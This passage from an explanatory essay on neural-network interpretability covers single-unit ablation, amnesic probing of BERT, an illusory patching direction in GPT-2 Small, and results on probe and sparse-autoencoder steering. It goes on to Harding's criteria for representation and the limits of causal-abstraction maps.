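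But overall performance is a poor measure of what a specialized unit does. If deleting a "dog" unit lowers accuracy on dogs by 30 percentage points and changes nothing else, overall accuracy falls by 3 points with ten equally common classes and by 0.03 points with a thousand. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) measured accuracy on each class separately and found that deleting a single unit often lowered it significantly for a few classes. A unit's selectivity predicted these drops reasonably well. The two studies are compatible because a unit can be important for recognizing dogs even if deleting it barely changes overall accuracy.

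Deleting one unit at a time also misses activity that the network duplicates. For example, if the output is the larger of two units' activities and the two are equal, deleting either unit leaves the output unchanged. *Selectivity considered harmful* suggests that this redundancy, among other limits of the method, could explain why single-unit deletion studies disagree.

### Removing a property instead of a unit

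If several units carry the same property, researchers can try to remove it from all of them at once. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT. They trained a linear probe to predict a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's activations. They deleted the directions the probe relied on, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this until a probe could do no better than always guessing the most common label. Then they checked how well BERT could still predict words.

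As a control, they deleted the same number of directions chosen at random. These are some of the results for the last layer, in per cent:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the commonest label | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 categories | 92.3 | 31.8 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 categories | 89.5 | 13.2 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
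| Grammatical relations | 76.0 | 11.4 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Whether a word starts a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe could tell fairly well whether a word started a phrase, yet removing that information did not harm BERT's word prediction. Removing part-of-speech information did far more harm than removing random directions, which is good evidence that BERT's predictions depended on it. The result for grammatical relations is much less informative, because the procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and removing that many at random did almost as much harm.

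Deleting a property can also delete whatever correlates with it. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the network the correct labels back and retrained its final step. When the deleted property was part of speech, with 45 categories, accuracy recovered from 12.3% to 92.7%, so losing that property was enough to account for most of the drop in accuracy.

The result for phrases needs two qualifications. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer needed them by the last. The experiment also left the words to be predicted visible, which makes the task easy. When the researchers hid them, as in BERT's original training, removing phrase-boundary information lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 57.5%. The last layer may therefore use phrase boundaries slightly, but far less than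 a probe accuracy of 85% might suggest.

### A patch through a dormant pathway

An intervention can also change the output when the network doesn't normally use the activity in question. Makelov and colleagues explain this with a small network that amounts to the two-unit example plus one more unit. With the units renumbered to match that example, unit 3 is always zero, but it has a strong connection to the output:

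h = (x, x, 0)

y = h₂ + 2h₃

Unit 1 still has no connection to the output. We can patch along the direction that weights units 1 and 3 equally, from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. The activations in the two runs are (5, 5, 0) and (1, 1, 0). They differ along this direction only because unit 1 differs, but the patch splits this difference of 4 equally between units 1 and 3, adding 2 to each. The activations become (3, 1, 2), and the output is 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, the same as when x = 5.

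Unit 1 varies with x but has no effect on the output. The patch connects it to unit 3, which could affect the output but never varies, and so creates a pathway that the network doesn't otherwise use. A researcher who saw only the result of the patch would wrongly conclude that the direction carries x to the output.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in the language model GPT-2 Small. If a sentence mentions that Mary and John went shopping and then breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model correctly continues with "Mary". Earlier work had traced part of this ability to a signal about which name came first, passed from components in layers 7 and 8 to components in layers 9 to 11. The MLP in layer 8, a block of 3,072 units between them, seemed to contribute almost nothing. Yet an optimization procedure found a direction in that block that appeared to carry the signal.

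They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names and measured how far the model's preference for the correct name fell. A fall of 100% would mean that the model had, on average, no preference left.

| Patched activity | Fall in preference |
|---|---|
| The whole MLP in layer 8 | −8% |
| The direction found in that MLP | 46.7% |
| The same direction without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% |
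| A direction found in the residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that later layers' weights cancel | 127.5% |

The first two rows reveal the illusion, because patching one direction had a large effect, while patching the whole block containing it slightly strengthened the correct answer. Removing the part of the direction that could not influence the output also eliminated most of its effect. The residual stream, the running total of activity that each layer reads and adds to, passed the same test easily, so the direction found there is a much better candidate for the signal.

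Alternatively, the block might really carry the signal in two sets of directions that normally cancel out, and the patch might have changed only one of them. Makelov and colleagues consider this possible but unlikely, since their analysis suggests that almost any such block between two communicating components would contain a direction like the one patched.

Panzeri and colleagues had a similar concern about artificial patterns of neural activity. In a network, a researcher can check for such patterns directly by recording how much each part of a direction varies on ordinary inputs.

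### Features that detect and features that steer

A practical test of a labelled feature in a language model is whether boosting it makes the model write about what the label describes. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared ways of finding a direction for each of 500 concepts in two Gemma models. They measured how well each direction detected its concept by the chance that a passage with the concept would score higher than one without it. To test steering, they added the direction to the model's activations while it answered unrelated instructions. Another language model rated the answers from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero.

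| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| A direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature chosen because it detects the concept best | 0.917 | 0.157 |
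| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The probe detected concepts almost perfectly but was among the worst methods at steering. Choosing an autoencoder feature by how well it detected the concept, rather than by its label, greatly improved detection but did not improve steering.

The neurons A = X + Z and B = Z suggest one reason why a good probe can steer badly. The best probe for X subtracts B from A, so its direction is (1, −1). But when X normally rises by 1, only A changes, so the activity moves along (1, 0). Steering along the probe's direction raises A and lowers B, which has the same effect on later layers as raising X by 2 and lowering Z by 1. If the network uses Z for something else, such as grammar, the text will get worse. The difference between average activations with and without the concept avoids this problem as long as the average of Z is the same in both cases, and it did score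 higher than the probe.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that researchers had been steering with the wrong autoencoder features. For each feature, they used the model's weights to list the 20 tokens its direction promotes most. For the input score, they took the tokens that most activate the feature and computed the fraction that are also on this list. For the output score, they boosted the feature while the model continued the phrase "In my experience," and measured how likely a token from the list became.

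One feature in layer 8 of a Gemma model was active on the word "primary". Its input score was 0.82 and its output score was almost zero. Boosting it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and boosting it moderately produced a sensible sentence about a girl's hair. In a sample of 100 features from every layer of two models, features rarely scored high on both measures. Features in the first half of the layers mostly tracked the input, and features in the last third mostly drove the output.

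Arad and colleagues repeated Wu and colleagues' steering test on the larger Gemma model, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1. The average rose from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. The two- to threefold improvement they claim is relative to the lower figures that Wu and colleagues had reported, so the filter accounts for only part of it. The filter also removes the concepts that go with the rejected features, while the averages for rival methods include every concept. The results still support the main claim that what activates a feature is a poor guide to what the feature will do.

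However, a network may still use a feature that has a low output score. Features in the middle layers tended to score low on both measures, and Arad and colleagues suggest that these features play intermediate roles. For example, the signal in GPT-2 about which name came first helps determine whether the model writes "Mary" or "John", but it doesn't promote any word of its own, so it wouldn't show up in a list of promoted tokens.

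*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) examined the common practice of ranking features by how closely their activity correlates with a behaviour and steering with the highest-ranked. Across several methods and tasks, this ranking didn't identify the most effective features. This may be partly because autoencoders often split one concept among several similar features, and some lower-ranked ones steer about as well as the highest-ranked. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues, in direct response to Wu and colleagues, that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. Its experiments used labels from Stack Exchange forums and steered the same Gemma model.

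Researchers can also train a probe on labels that record the effect of an intervention. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* took its labels from the results of patching, so a successful probe predicted an effect of the activity and not just a property of the text.

### Harding's criteria

Philosophers have tried to specify what such experiments need to establish. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes that a network's activations represent a property during a task if they meet three criteria:

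- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the network uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

Harding gives the example of a version of BERT that was trained to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room." A researcher suggests that the model represented "waltzes" as a verb. A probe can test whether the activations carry information about parts of speech, and removing that information can test whether the model's classifications depend on it. To test for misrepresentation, the researcher could change the activation for "waltzes" so that later layers process the word as a noun. If the model then classified the sentence as grammatical, the misrepresentation of "waltzes" would explain the original error.

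These criteria resemble Birch and Smortchkova's conditions for neurons but are easier to apply. Misrepresentation requires a standard of success, which biologists have to infer from an animal's evolution or learning. Harding takes it from the task, which has its own measure of good and bad outputs. But engineers often train a model to predict text and then retrain it for something else, and it isn't obvious which training should set the standard for an activation.

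*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts nearly the same condition on information and a related one on use, but rejects the criterion of misrepresentation. It argues that calling a state a representation or a misrepresentation doesn't explain anything by itself, so a test for representation needn't include the possibility of error. It also argues that tying representation to a task makes the concept less general. Dropping the criterion is reasonable if the aim is only to find states that influence behaviour. But without a standard of error, Fodor's disjunction problem returns, because a researcher could relabel the activation for "waltzes" so that the model had made no mistake.

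*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) goes further than Harding by requiring a network's operations to be sensitive to what a state is about, not just to the state's position among other states. It is hard to see how ablation or patching could establish this, because they only change a state's position and record the result.

### Maps that fit any network

Researchers sometimes want to show that a network follows a whole algorithm, not just that it uses one feature. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops a general theory for such claims. Roughly, a network implements an algorithm if changing its activations has the same effects as changing the corresponding variables in the algorithm.

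To test this, researchers need an alignment map, which translates activations into the algorithm's variables and back. In the task with Mary and John, for instance, the algorithm might have a single variable for the order of the names. Researchers use the map to replace the variable's value in one sentence with its value from another, then check whether the network gives the name the algorithm predicts.

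Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is empty if the map can be as complicated as one likes. Any algorithm for a task then fits any network that performs the task, under fairly weak conditions:

- One could list the possible inputs, as one can with finite strings of text.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
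- In every layer, some pattern of activations would produce each possible output.
- The order of the network's layers can match the order of the algorithm's steps.

This is because the map can compute the algorithm itself. The activations identify the input, so the map can calculate any variable in the algorithm from them. It can then output a pattern of activations that produces the answer the algorithm predicts, since some pattern leads to each output.

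Sutter and colleagues also found this in practice when they trained alignment maps for Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a complicated map, models with random parameters matched the algorithm on 100% of test cases, though they couldn't do the task at all. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map worked almost perfectly throughout training, while a linear map came close only once training was complete.

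Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the proof shows only that a suitable map exists. It doesn't show that researchers could learn the map from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. In a simpler task, one of the three algorithms they tried never rose above about 50% accuracy with any of the maps, probably because even the complicated map wasn't powerful enough.

Powerful probes had the same weakness in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. Limiting the map to linear translations removes the problem but assumes that the network stores its features linearly, and some features apparently aren't stored that way. It also isn't a complete safeguard, because the misleading direction in GPT-2 was linear. Comparing the trained model with a random network helps, as it did with automatic labels. If a linear map fits only the trained model, that is evidence about what training changed.

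### Which of Brette's arguments transfer

The distinction between correlation and use applies fully to artificial networks. Examples include the unit that no output depends on, the phrase boundaries in BERT and the probes that can't steer the model. Researchers can test whether a feature is used more easily in a network than in a brain, because they can run the same input twice and change a single number the second time. A network also has no counterpart to the unrecorded arousal in Jones and Kording's equations, so researchers can measure how much of an effect passes through a given unit.

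Brette's argument about meaning applies only partly to artificial networks. Later layers of a network lack the researcher's labels, just as the brain lacks the experimenter's table. But training adjusts earlier and later layers together to reduce the same errors, much as rewards shape both players in Skyrms's signalling game. Later layers can therefore learn to respond suitably to a signal without a table. Interventions on activations alone don't show whether a language model's "dog" feature concerns dogs or only the way people use the word.

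The argument about time windows applies poorly to language models. Unlike a spike count in an experimenter's window, an activation is an exact value at a particular layer and token, and the next step of the computation takes it as input. But interpretability researchers also create their own summaries. Wu and colleagues, for example, combined a direction's activity across all the tokens in a passage into one detection score, which no part of the model receives.

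Brette's point about loops applies between tokens but not within a single step of most language models, where activity passes through the layers in one direction. Each token a model produces becomes part of its next input. If a researcher boosts a "hair" feature and the model writes "hair" over and over, the words already written may contribute as much to the later repetitions as the feature does. Arad and colleagues' output score avoids this problem because it measures only the next token.

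Even a clean intervention may fail to confirm a label. If a researcher ablated the hypothetical "Hello Tom" feature in every passage where it was active, the model's output might change each time. That would show that the feature influences the output, but the label "the name Tom" would fit all of those passages and still be too broad.

A label can also be right about a feature's inputs and wrong about its effects. Arad and colleagues describe a feature in layer 18 whose strongest activations were mostly on forms of the word "contact". When they boosted it, the model wrote repeatedly about "lenses".
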